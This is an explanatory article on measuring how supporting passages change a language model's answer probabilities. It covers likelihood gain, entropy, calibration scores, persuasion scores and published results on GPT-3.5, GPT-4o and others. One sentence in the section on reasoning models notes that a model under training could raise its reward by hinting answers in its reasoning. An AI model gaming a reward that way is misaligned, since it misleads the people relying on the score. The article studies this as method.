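# Do language models become more confident when an answer is grounded in a specific context? Measuring the effect of evidence on token likelihood

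## Token probabilities, confidence and evidence

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chatbot writes its reply by repeatedly using those probabilities to pick a piece and adding it to the text. The probabilities can also show how likely a given answer is under the model, first with the question alone and then with a passage placed before it. If the passage supports the answer, the probability should rise. People who rely on a model to answer from documents need to know whether it does and what a rise would mean.

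### From logits to the probability of an answer

The pieces, called *tokens*, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so the probabilities sum to 1.

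In this example, a language model is asked, "Which river runs through Ludlow?" Ludlow is a town in the west of England, and the answer is the Teme. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model has only three candidates for its next token: "Severn", "Wye" and "Te", the first half of "Teme". An experimenter runs the question alone, then again after the sentence "Ludlow's old bridge crosses the Teme, which later joins the Severn." The figures are invented.

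| Next token | Logit, no passage | Probability, no passage | Logit, with passage | Probability, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severn | 3 | 0.665 | 3 | 0.018 |
| Te | 2 | 0.245 | 7 | 0.980 |
| Wye | 1 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.002 |

Only one logit moved, yet all three probabilities changed, because softmax divides up a fixed total.

Each figure is a *conditional probability*, the probability of a token given all the text before it. The probability of a longer answer is the product of these figures. If "me" follows "Te" with probability 0.90 without the passage and 0.99 with it, "Teme" has a probability of about 0.22 without the passage and 0.97 with it. Multiplying many probabilities soon gives numbers too small to work with easily, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The *log-probability* of "Teme" is −1.51 without the passage and −0.03 with it, where 0 would mean certainty. The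 difference, 1.48, is the *likelihood gain*, measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Since e to the power 1.48 is about 4.4, the passage made the answer 4.4 times as probable as it was in the *no-context baseline*, the run without a passage.

### Four things called confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least four different quantities, which do not always rise and fall together, so the 0.97 may not be the model's confidence that the river is the Teme.

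The figure in the example is the *answer likelihood*, the probability of one fixed string of tokens. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, point out that it reflects only how probable it is that the answer "follows" the prompt, based on the training data. It therefore depends on wording as well as truth. "Messi emerged victorious in the 2022 World Cup" is a slightly odd way to put a fact, which can lower its score. Each extra token also adds a negative term to the log-probability, so many researchers divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. This still gives every token equal weight, although some matter much more than others. If the question is what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969, an answer that repeats the date and mentions Buzz Aldrin contains several tokens with little bearing on whether it is correct. Lin and colleagues reweighted the tokens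 by how much attention the network gave each one while checking its own answer. The new score separated right answers from wrong ones better than plain likelihood did in Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

Comparing the answer's probability with and without a passage removes some of this problem, because the answer's wording is the same both times. But a passage that shares the answer's phrasing can make that phrasing more probable whether or not it supports the claim. The 0.22 was also only part of the probability the model gave to the Teme, since "the River Teme" and "It's the Teme" would have had probabilities of their own.

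*Entropy* measures the spread of the whole distribution. It is the negative sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm. Three equally likely tokens give 1.10 nats, and complete certainty gives 0. In the Ludlow example, the true passage lowers the entropy of the next token from 0.83 to 0.11. Lin and colleagues usefully reserve the word "uncertainty" for properties of the distribution and "confidence" for a score attached to a particular answer. If a false passage raised the logit of "Severn" to 7 and left the other two at their baseline values, entropy would drop to 0.06, lower than with the true passage, while the probability of "Te" would fall below 1 percent. A researcher who recorded only entropy would see a gain in confidence without knowing which river the model now favored.

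*Sampling agreement* measures confidence without access to token probabilities. The experimenter asks the model the same question, for example, ten times with random sampling on. If seven replies name the River Teme, that answer scores 0.7. The experimenter has to decide when differently worded replies count as the same answer. The score also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probability distribution before the model picks each token.

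*Stated confidence* is a figure, such as "90%", that the model writes when a user asks for one. The model generates this figure like any other text, so it need not match the probabilities that produced the answer.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) compared stated confidence, sampling agreement and token probability on 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In one test, they gave the models pairs of passages that both contained the correct answer but differed in reliability. Stated confidence and sampling agreement were significantly higher with the more reliable passage, but token probability was not. A claim that a model "became more confident" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

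### What an outsider can see

With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, a researcher can compute all four, which is a large part of why so much published work uses open models of modest size. The closed commercial models of late 2026 mostly return only text, so researchers studying them usually have to rely on sampling agreement and stated confidence.

OpenAI is the partial exception. *Using GPT-6*, its developer guide as of November 2026, requires requests to leave out the log-probability options unless their reasoning effort is "none", meaning that the model answers without first writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they can still return log-probabilities. Developers posting in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* in spring 2026 got them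 from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, with some server errors. The restriction on reasoning makes some sense, because once a model has written working that ends in "so the river is the Teme", the next "Teme" is likely to be nearly certain, and its probability reveals little about what the passage contributed.

Log-probabilities are less available from other providers. According to xAI's *Chat Completions* reference page, models from grok-4.20 onward silently ignore requests for them. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, the layer that lets developers use Claude models with OpenAI's software also silently ignores these requests. For Google's models, the evidence is a 2026 forum exchange, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, in which J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities but the newer models did not. The reply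 was that this is intended behavior for the whole Gemini 3 series.

Even sampling several answers to the same question has become harder with some providers. xAI still lets a developer request several answers at once, but Anthropic's compatibility layer allows only one per request. In its migration guide for Gemini 4, Google Cloud tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for more than one candidate answer. Measuring agreement between Gemini 4's answers therefore means sending the same question repeatedly, at the level of randomness Google has chosen.

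Even the services that still provide log-probabilities return them only for the tokens the model has just written and a short list of the most likely alternatives at each position (at most eight on the older xAI models). If the model writes "Severn" and "Te", the first token of "Teme", is not on the list, the experimenter gets no score for "Teme".

### Prior knowledge and retrieved passages

For most questions, a model has some *prior knowledge*, meaning what it can answer from training alone, with no passage in the prompt. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 84.6 percent of questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia collection, without evidence. Prior knowledge limits how much evidence can raise an answer's likelihood. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.90 can gain at most 0.11 nats of log-likelihood, however good the passage. A small gain may therefore mean that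 the model did not use the evidence, or that the evidence could add almost nothing.

Passages usually reach a model through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system searches a collection of documents for passages that seem related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In the basic setup, the model's parameters don't change, so any shift in the answer's probability comes from conditioning on the added text. The search can also return passages that are irrelevant, outdated or false, so experimenters test these as well as helpful ones.

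### How a rational reader would respond

To say whether a model responds well to such passages, one needs a standard. Kim and colleagues take theirs from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and measures it by probability. Write H for a claim, E for a piece of evidence and θ for everything the reader knew beforehand. Then:

- supporting evidence raises the probability of the claim: P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ);
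- contrary evidence lowers it: P(H | E, θ) < P(H | θ);
- irrelevant text leaves it alone: P(H | E, θ) = P(H | θ);
- stronger evidence E′ raises it further than weaker evidence E″: P(H | E′, θ) > P(H | E″, θ).

Kim and colleagues state each of these as an "if and only if". Read literally, these statements are impossible to violate, because if "supporting" just means "raises this reader's probability", then any passage that raises the probability counts as supporting evidence. The standard can test a model only when someone other than the model decides what each passage supports. Kim and colleagues decided this when they constructed their evidence. They took questions with known answers and supporting passages, replaced the sentences with conflicting ones to make contrary evidence, and used another question's passage as irrelevant evidence. To vary the strength of the evidence, they changed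 features such as its source, comparing a reputable authority with an anonymous online post.

The verdicts are therefore only as reliable as the labels, and some labels are disputable. One category is "coincidental" evidence, which reaches the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. Such evidence sometimes raised the models' confidence, which Kim and colleagues count as a fault. But a friend's vague memory that the river is the Teme is some reason to think so, and a careful reader would become slightly more confident. A model would deserve more criticism if its confidence rose as much after the vague memory as after a survey map.

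The standard also applies to how a reader responds to evidence, not to whether the resulting answer is true. A reader who knows nothing about Ludlow and finds the Severn named in an apparently sound guidebook should lower the probability of the Teme, even though the Teme is correct. A model that abandons a correct answer after reading a false passage is therefore not necessarily irrational. Whether it is depends on how much evidence the model already had and whether anything in the passage gave reason to distrust it.

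The measurement also doesn't fully match the theory, because H is a claim and a language model assigns probabilities to strings. An irrelevant paragraph full of one-word answers could raise the probability of the bare word "Teme" and lower that of "It's the Teme" without changing the probability of the claim. A token can also become more likely just because it appeared in the prompt, an effect called *contextual entrainment*. So a shift after irrelevant text departs from the Bayesian standard only if the probability of the claim itself has changed.

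### Calibration and its scores

A model could meet all four conditions and still be badly overconfident, because they constrain only the direction in which its confidence changes, not its level. *Calibration* measures whether the level matches accuracy. For example, about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence should be right. To see how the usual scores work, suppose a model gives ten answers: five at confidence 0.9, of which four are right, and five at 0.6, of which two are right.

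*Expected calibration error* sorts answers into bins by confidence and measures the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The score is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and a perfect score is 0. Here, one bin has an average confidence of 0.9 and a 0.8 share of right answers, and the other has 0.6 and 0.4, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the score is 0.15.

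The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The average over the ten answers is 0.225, and again lower is better.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

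AUROC often appears in discussions of calibration, but it measures ranking. Halving every confidence in the example leaves AUROC at 0.71 but raises expected calibration error to 0.225. Conversely, a model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70 percent of the time has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. The Brier score, which is sensitive to both poor calibration and poor ranking, is 0.21 for that model. Lin and colleagues say ranking is their main interest, so their improved score should be read as a measure of ranking.

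### Three questions in one

Whether language models become more confident when an answer is grounded in a specific context involves three questions that need different experiments. The first is whether the answer's probability rises when supporting evidence is added to the prompt. The second is whether it rises because the model uses the passage's information about the question (*evidence use*) or only because the passage contains the answer's words. The third is whether the resulting confidence matches how often the model is right.

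A yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a model might simply repeat whichever river it has just read about. If it were given true passages that each name a single river, its confidence would rise sharply and its answers would nearly always be correct, so it would look well calibrated. The fault would show only if a passage were false or, like the sentence about Ludlow's bridge, named two rivers and gave a reason to choose only one.

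## Scoring the same answer with and without the evidence

To find out whether a passage raises an answer's probability, an experimenter computes that probability twice and changes only the passage. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, define the result for a question Q, a passage C and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T:

likelihood gain = Σ log p(yₜ | Q, C, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − Σ log p(yₜ | Q, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

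Each sum runs over the answer's tokens. The subtraction is easy, but the result depends on several choices that researchers make differently.

### The procedure

The experimenter fixes the exact text of the answer, including capital letters and punctuation, usually by taking the reference answer from a question set. The question and template stay the same in the runs with and without the evidence. In each run, the model reads the prompt with the answer attached, and the experimenter records the probability it gives to each answer token in turn. Researchers call this *teacher forcing*. The model's own predictions never enter the text, so even an answer it would never generate gets a score. The method needs no sampling and only one pass through the network per prompt. The gain for each question is the answer's log-probability with the evidence minus its log-probability without it.

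Holding the template constant matters because the prompt's wording can change the score even without evidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and scored the same strings under different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and its probability. Neither prompt contained any evidence. An experimenter who adds both a passage and the instruction "Answer using the passage below" therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

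Tokenization can also differ between runs. Many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so "Teme" at the very start of a reply and "Teme" after "Answer:" may be different tokens. To help prevent such differences, Kim and Kang tokenized the prompt and the answer separately and then joined them. They also found that Qwen3.5-9B's scores changed with padding, the filler that brings prompts in a batch to equal length, so they scored its inputs one at a time. The effect of padding is worth checking because prompts with a passage are much longer than prompts without one.

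Removing text also shortens the context and moves later tokens, and *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) points out that part of the measured change may come from this. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the no-context baseline with an average over documents retrieved for other questions. It used the gain as a reward to train models to write better search queries, and an empty baseline gave the worst results, mainly on questions that require several documents. This is evidence about which score trains a model better, not about which one measures the effect of evidence better, and random documents can have effects of their own. An experimenter can run both baselines, since the empty one measures the effect of adding the passage and the random one measures the effect of having this passage instead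 of some other text.

A comparison of two passages does not need the no-context run, because its log-probability cancels out. The gain from passage A minus the gain from passage B equals the answer's log-probability with A minus its log-probability with B, which Liu and colleagues call contextual relative utility.

Finally, the experimenter repeats the measurement over many questions and tests the paired differences. Suppose three answers have log-probabilities of −0.5, −4.0 and −9.0 without evidence and −0.2, −3.5 and −8.6 with it. The scores vary much more between questions than they change with evidence, so a test that treated them as two unrelated groups would probably find no difference. A paired test instead uses the gains of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, which are all positive and similar. Kim and Kang used a paired bootstrap for their own comparisons. This method repeatedly draws questions at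 random with replacement, keeping both scores for each question together, recalculates the result each time and reports the range that holds the middle 95 percent of results.

### Why the answer has to stay fixed

Comparing the model's confidence in its own answer with and without the passage can mislead, because the answer itself may change. In the Ludlow example, the model's top answer was the Severn without the passage, at 0.665, and the Teme with it, at 0.97. The difference between those figures doesn't show how the passage affected either river's probability. The probability of "Teme" actually rose from 0.22 to 0.97. With the false passage that raised the Severn's logit to 7, the model's confidence in its own answer would have risen even more, from 0.665 to 0.99, even though the probability of the correct answer would have fallen to nearly zero.

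A model's own answer also has an advantage under the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang took two answers to the same question from the same model, one written under a prompt asking for a guess and a probability and the other under a plain instruction to answer. The two scored almost the same after the bare question, but under the guess-and-probability prompt, the answer written there scored 0.187 higher. The same bias affects an experiment that scores the model's no-context answer both with and without the context. The model produced that answer because it was probable without the context, so its score is more likely to fall than to rise when the context is added. A reference answer chosen in advance does not have this bias. Calibration studies still need scores for the model's own answers, because the confidence figure and the judgment of right or wrong must refer to the same answer.

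### A worked example

Suppose a correct answer has two tokens. Without evidence, the model assigns the first token a probability of 0.20 and the second, given the first, 0.50. With a supporting passage, these probabilities rise to 0.80 and 0.95.

| | Without evidence | With evidence | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Second token | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Whole answer | 0.10 | 0.76 | 2.03 |

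Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 without the evidence and 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 with it, so the evidence made the answer 7.6 times as probable. The likelihood gain is ln 0.76 − ln 0.10, or about 2.03 nats. Dividing by two tokens gives 1.01 nats per token.

The probability rises by 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66. A third scale uses *odds*, the probability of an answer divided by the probability of everything else. The odds rise from 0.10/0.90 ≈ 0.11 to 0.76/0.24 ≈ 3.17. Their logarithm, the *log-odds*, rises by 1.15 − (−2.20), or about 3.35.

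### Ceilings and tiny probabilities

These three scales can rank the same passages in opposite orders.

| Probability without and with evidence | Likelihood gain | Log-odds change | Probability change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.001 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0.00099 |
| 0.10 to 0.76 | 2.03 | 3.35 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.09 |

The first row has by far the largest likelihood gain, yet the model would still give the right answer only about once in a thousand tries. An average over questions can therefore come mostly from answers that remain very unlikely even with the evidence. Researchers who train models on these gains have to limit the effect of such large values. Liang and colleagues compress any gain above 3 nats per token. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a cruder method, capping the change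 at each step, can hide an improvement. In its example, a first search raises the answer's average log-probability per token from −8 to −4, a second lowers it to −7, and a third changes nothing, for an overall gain of 1 nat. If the trainer caps each step at 2 nats in either direction, the +4 becomes +2, the −3 becomes −2, and the total is zero. Even the highest value, −4, corresponds to a per-token probability of only 0.018.

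In the last row, the model already gave the answer a high probability without the evidence, so the likelihood gain had almost no room to grow. The log-odds change has no such ceiling, and it fits Bayes' rule, which says that evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a fixed ratio, the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by 11. Evidence of the same strength would raise a probability of 0.10 to 0.55. The log-odds change is 2.40 in both cases, but the likelihood gain is 0.10 in the first and 1.70 in the second. Near certainty, however, log-odds can exaggerate small differences. A move from 0.99 to 0.999 adds another 2.31, although few users would notice it. No single scale is right for every purpose, so it helps to report the starting probability along with the change.

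The ceiling affects real measurements. Bouke used the gain to detect unsupported sentences in answers written from retrieved documents, expecting these sentences to lose little likelihood when the documents were removed. On RAGTruth, a human-labeled dataset, an unsupported sentence had a lower gain than a supported one 72 to 75 percent of the time, depending on which of six open models did the scoring. The signal was weakest on short factual questions, where the scoring model could answer from memory. None of the six models had written the answers. Researchers can score a closed model's text the same way, but the probabilities then come from the scoring model, not the model that wrote the text.

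Liang and colleagues saw small negative gains from good searches when the model already knew the answer, because the documents brought in competing facts. They set every gain between −0.5 and 0.5 nats per token to zero. Small effects were common in *InfoGain-RAG* (2025), which scored retrieved documents with Qwen2.5-7B. About 1.2 million combinations of question, answer and document scored between −0.05 and 0.05, while only 70,000 scored above 0.5 and 150,000 below −0.2. If the answer's probability was already high without the document, a small score may reflect a ceiling.

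Raw logits don't solve any of these problems, because they aren't comparable across prompts. If the network added 10 to every logit in the Ludlow example, the logit of "Te" would rise from 2 to 12, but every probability would stay the same. Only the differences between logits in the same run are meaningful. The meaning of "logit" also varies between papers. Lin and colleagues use it for the log-probability after softmax, which is safe to compare across prompts.

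### Length, wording and first tokens

Dividing by the number of tokens is one way to offset the sum's bias toward short answers. For multiple-choice tests, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also lists dividing by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits words. Another option is to subtract the log-probability the answer has after an empty or neutral prompt. According to *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), this removes a model's bias toward options that are likely regardless of the question. The subtraction resembles the likelihood gain, except that it takes away the question instead of the passage.

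The likelihood gain is the change in one answer's score when evidence is added, so it has no built-in preference for short answers. Length still matters when an experimenter averages over questions, because a twenty-token answer has more tokens whose likelihood can rise than a two-token one. Dividing by length makes the two more comparable but can overcorrect. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of grammar in small open models, the tokenizer split some singular verbs into two tokens but kept their plurals as one, and after early training the singular always had the higher per-token mean. This is probably because the second half of a word is easy to guess from the first, which raises the average. The sum of the token log-probabilities is the true log-probability of the string, and it is the better default for short answers.

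Some published gains are summed over tokens and others are averaged. Liu and colleagues define theirs as a sum but average over tokens when they compare passages. Liang and colleagues report nats per token, as does *InfoMem* (2026), which scores passages against an empty context to train models that take notes on long documents. The gain in the worked example is 2.03 as a sum and 1.01 as an average. *LUMOS* (2026) converts the per-token mean back into a probability, and Kim and Kang's scores of 0.149 and 0.732 are averages of such values. On that scale, the worked example rises from 0.32 to 0.87, but neither value is the probability that the model gives the answer.

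Scoring one fixed string also ignores other wordings of the same answer. Suppose that without a passage, the model gives "Teme" a probability of 0.08 and "the River Teme" 0.02, and that after a passage in full sentences the figures are 0.03 and 0.77. The short form has a gain of −0.98, which wrongly suggests that the passage made the answer less likely. Adding the two wordings gives 0.10 and 0.80, a gain of 2.08. Wang and colleagues score only the accepted answer with the fewest tokens, which takes little compute but is vulnerable to this problem. Liang and colleagues average the log-probabilities of all accepted answers, which would give a gain of 1.33 here, leaving length aside. Adding probabilities comes closer to measuring the model's confidence that the river is the Teme, but the wordings must not overlap. The product of token probabilities is the chance that a reply *begins* with a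 string, so "Teme" already covers "Teme, in Shropshire". Including the end-of-reply token limits the score to that exact answer.

Some researchers save effort by looking only at the first token, which is risky because different answers can start with the same token. "Te" could begin "Teme", but also "Tees" or "Test", two other rivers in England. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways the method can fail in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. The model may start with "I believe", so that no letter gets much probability, or it may start with "A" and continue "possible answer could be C". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token choice of Llama2-7b-Chat, a 2023 model, differed from its written answer in 51.4 percent of cases on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Forcing the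 model to start with a phrase such as "The answer is" helps, as long as the experimenter uses the same phrase in both runs.

### Scores for the whole distribution

The likelihood gain follows one answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to know how far a context c moves the whole set of answers to a question q, and they defined a *persuasion score*:

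persuasion score = Σ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

The sum runs over every possible answer a. This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the distributions with and without the context. Each logarithm is the likelihood gain of one answer, so the score is the average gain over all answers, weighted by their probabilities with the context. If all the wrong answers in the worked example are treated as one, the score is 0.76 × 2.03 + 0.24 × (−1.32), or 1.22 nats. The score is never negative, and it is zero only when the context doesn't change the probability of any answer.

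The persuasion score needs no correct answer, so it can be used to study which kinds of context change a model's answer probabilities and on which subjects they change most easily. But it doesn't show the direction of the change. If a model is split evenly between "yes" and "no", a context that raises the probability of "yes" to 0.9 scores 0.37 nats, and so does a context that lowers it to 0.1.

Du and colleagues tested the score on Pythia-6.9b, an open research model, with contexts on 122 topics. If the score measures persuasion, contexts that changed the model's answer to the one they contained should score higher than contexts that left its answer unchanged. The difference was significant for 59 percent of topics with open questions but only 34 percent with yes-or-no questions. This is modest support, perhaps partly because the researchers couldn't sum over all possible answers and used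 the distribution of the next token instead. They acknowledge that this approximation is noisy when the old and new answers begin with the same token.

In *How Persuasive Is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) added a direction. Their *targeted persuasion score* starts from a target distribution σ, which usually puts all its probability on one answer:

targeted persuasion score = W(p(· | q), σ) − W(p(· | c, q), σ)

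W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest weighted total of probability that must be moved to make one distribution match the other. The researcher chooses the weight of each move. In the basic version, moving probability from any other answer to the target has a weight of 1, so the distance is the probability not yet on the target. In the worked example, the score is 0.90 − 0.24 = 0.66, the change in the target's probability. The score is positive when the context brings the model closer to the target, and in the basic version it always lies between −1 and 1.

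Other costs make the score more informative when some wrong answers are closer to the target than others. Suppose the target rating for a film is 9 out of 9, and a model rates it 3 before reading a review and 7 after. The basic score is 0, because the model never gives a 9. If the cost is the distance between ratings divided by 9, the score is 6/9 − 2/9, or 0.44. Oddly, the printed formula for ratings assigns zero cost to moving text that isn't a rating, so a context that made the model stop giving numbers would look like successful persuasion.

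Nguyen and colleagues checked the basic score on 500 questions about official languages, each preceded by a false statement, using Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Scores were generally higher when the model switched to the false answer. Some were also high when it didn't switch, because the false answer had become much more probable but still wasn't the most likely one. In a second test, the model read sentences that used a word in one of its four senses. As expected, these moved it significantly toward that sense for all but 7.75 percent of the 400 senses. These are good results, but the score requires a finite list of possible answers. The word-sense test had only four definitions to choose from, and in the language test the researchers again used the next token, drawn from the model's whole vocabulary, in place of the full answer.

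Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SePer*, dealt with open-ended answers by sampling. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample ten replies to the question and record the probability of each.
2. Group replies that mean the same thing, using a separate model that judges whether one text implies another.
3. Add up the probability of the groups that match the reference answer.
4. Repeat with the retrieved passages in the prompt and subtract.

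The name is short for "semantic perplexity", but Dai and colleagues compute the score by subtracting the probability of the correct meaning without the passages from its probability with them. A higher score is therefore better, whereas *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability, falls as confidence rises. If the ten percent and 76 percent in the worked example were the probabilities of the correct meaning, the score would again be 0.66, and perplexity would fall from 10 to 1.3. One version of the score counts only groups that match the reference, and a softer one gives partial credit for near matches.

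This handles the "River Teme" problem but introduces sampling error. If the correct meaning has a probability of 0.10, ten samples will miss it about 35 percent of the time, and its estimated starting value will be zero. Dai and colleagues found that ten samples did almost as well as twenty in their tests.

Those tests used Llama-2-7b-chat and compared the score with human labels of which passages were helpful. For the softer version, the correlation was 0.77 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 0.91 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, but only 0.53 on MS MARCO, another set of search queries. It ranged from 0.46 to 0.66 on questions that need several passages, where the researchers had divided the credit equally among the passages. Checking whether the replies contained the right answer did worse on every set, and ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with the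 labels. For the single-passage sets, Dai and colleagues had removed the questions that the model could already answer. That made the labels fairer, but the correlations provide little evidence about cases where the model already finds the answer very likely without the passage.

### Models that reason before answering

All of these scores assume that the answer comes directly after the prompt. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so the answer's probability also depends on that text. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows the effect in models that answer questions about images. In its experiment, a model reasoned and answered, then did both again with the earlier text still in context. The answer's log-probability rose almost to zero, meaning near certainty, after a single round. This can happen even when the answer doesn't appear word for word in the reasoning. *Consilience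 for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also warns that the final answer tokens can have artificially high confidence whatever the quality of the reasoning, and leaves them out of its confidence score.

A model's confidence in its answer often rises abruptly during reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, most values were close to the level with no reasoning or the level with all of it, and in most cases a single sentence caused the jump. A passage may have led the model to write that sentence, but scoring the answer after the sentence would not show the passage's effect.

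One solution is to score the reference answer without the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues use a separate prompt that contains only the question and the retrieved documents, because a model under training could otherwise raise its score by hinting at answers in its reasoning. This isolates what the documents contribute, but users may never see the model answer this way. *LUMOS* instead scores the question, the reasoning and the answer as one sequence, so the result depends on the particular reasoning the model wrote.

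The probability that matters to a user is an average over all the reasoning the model might produce. An experimenter can estimate it by sampling many pieces of reasoning under each condition, scoring the fixed answer after each one, and averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose that with the passage, eight of ten samples give the Teme a probability of 0.99, and the other two give the Severn nearly all the probability, leaving the Teme at 0.01. The average for the Teme is 0.79. Averaging the log-probabilities instead would give the equivalent of 0.39, because the two low values pull the result down sharply. When nearly every value is close to 0 or 1, the correct average is almost the same as the share of samples that reach the answer, so for these models the answer likelihood measures nearly the same thing as sampling agreement but takes more computation.

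## What supporting evidence does to the probability of an answer

In nearly every published test, adding a passage that supports an answer makes the model more confident. Confidence sometimes barely rises and sometimes jumps from about 0.1 to almost 1, depending heavily on how well the model could answer without the passage. Most of the data come from models that were several generations old by late 2026.

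### Early measurements

*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. Each question was a statement with a blank, such as "Allan Sandage works in the field of ___", and every answer was a single token. The large version of BERT ranked the right word first 30.5 percent of the time without context, 42.8 percent with the first paragraph returned by a search system, and 63.6 percent with a Wikipedia snippet about the subject.

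For the astronomer Sandage, BERT's top guess without context was "engineering", with a log-probability of −3.1 (a probability of about 0.045). When BERT was given a retrieved paragraph, its log-probability for "astronomy" rounded to zero, which is a probability close to 1. The printed part of that paragraph discusses variable stars and galaxies but never uses the word "astronomy", so BERT may have inferred the answer. On the largest of the three question sets, retrieved paragraphs that did not contain the answer improved only 3.2 percent of BERT's predictions and worsened 3.9 percent, a small net loss. Paragraphs that contained the answer improved 14.0 percent and worsened 2.4 percent.

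Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a 52-billion-parameter model to estimate, before answering, the probability that it knew the answer. This estimate differs from the probability of the answer itself. The model gave 18 percent when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78 percent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The training had used only questions without source texts, so the model had generalized from questions it could answer from memory to questions it could answer from the prompt. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average estimate, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

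Kadavath and colleagues also added hints to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Longer portions of a correct solution generally raised the estimate more. Solutions that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but less than correct ones did, and solutions to other problems lowered it.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with more and less of a passage

The most complete figures for commercial models come from Kim and colleagues, who asked models each question without evidence and with six kinds of evidence. They used 1,095 science questions from SciQ, 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 622 from GSM8K, though GPT-4o answered only 200 from each because of the cost. The supporting evidence was an explanation for SciQ, a Wikipedia passage for TriviaQA and a worked solution for GSM8K. In one condition, they deleted some sentences from this evidence. The table gives the average token probability of the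 models' answers.

| Model and questions | No passage | 20% kept | 50% kept | 70% kept | Whole passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, SciQ | 0.671 | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.751 | 0.781 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.822 | 0.843 | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.218 | 0.532 | 0.765 | 0.894 | 0.932 |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.621 | 0.669 | 0.744 | 0.785 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.837 | 0.858 | 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
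| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 0.354 | 0.599 | 0.755 | 0.856 | 0.865 |

The whole passage raised token probability in all six rows, and the probability rose at every step as more of the passage was included, with one exception. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, it was slightly lower with a fifth of the passage than with none. This steady increase is better evidence than a single comparison with and without a passage, because it suggests that the passage's content matters and not just its presence.

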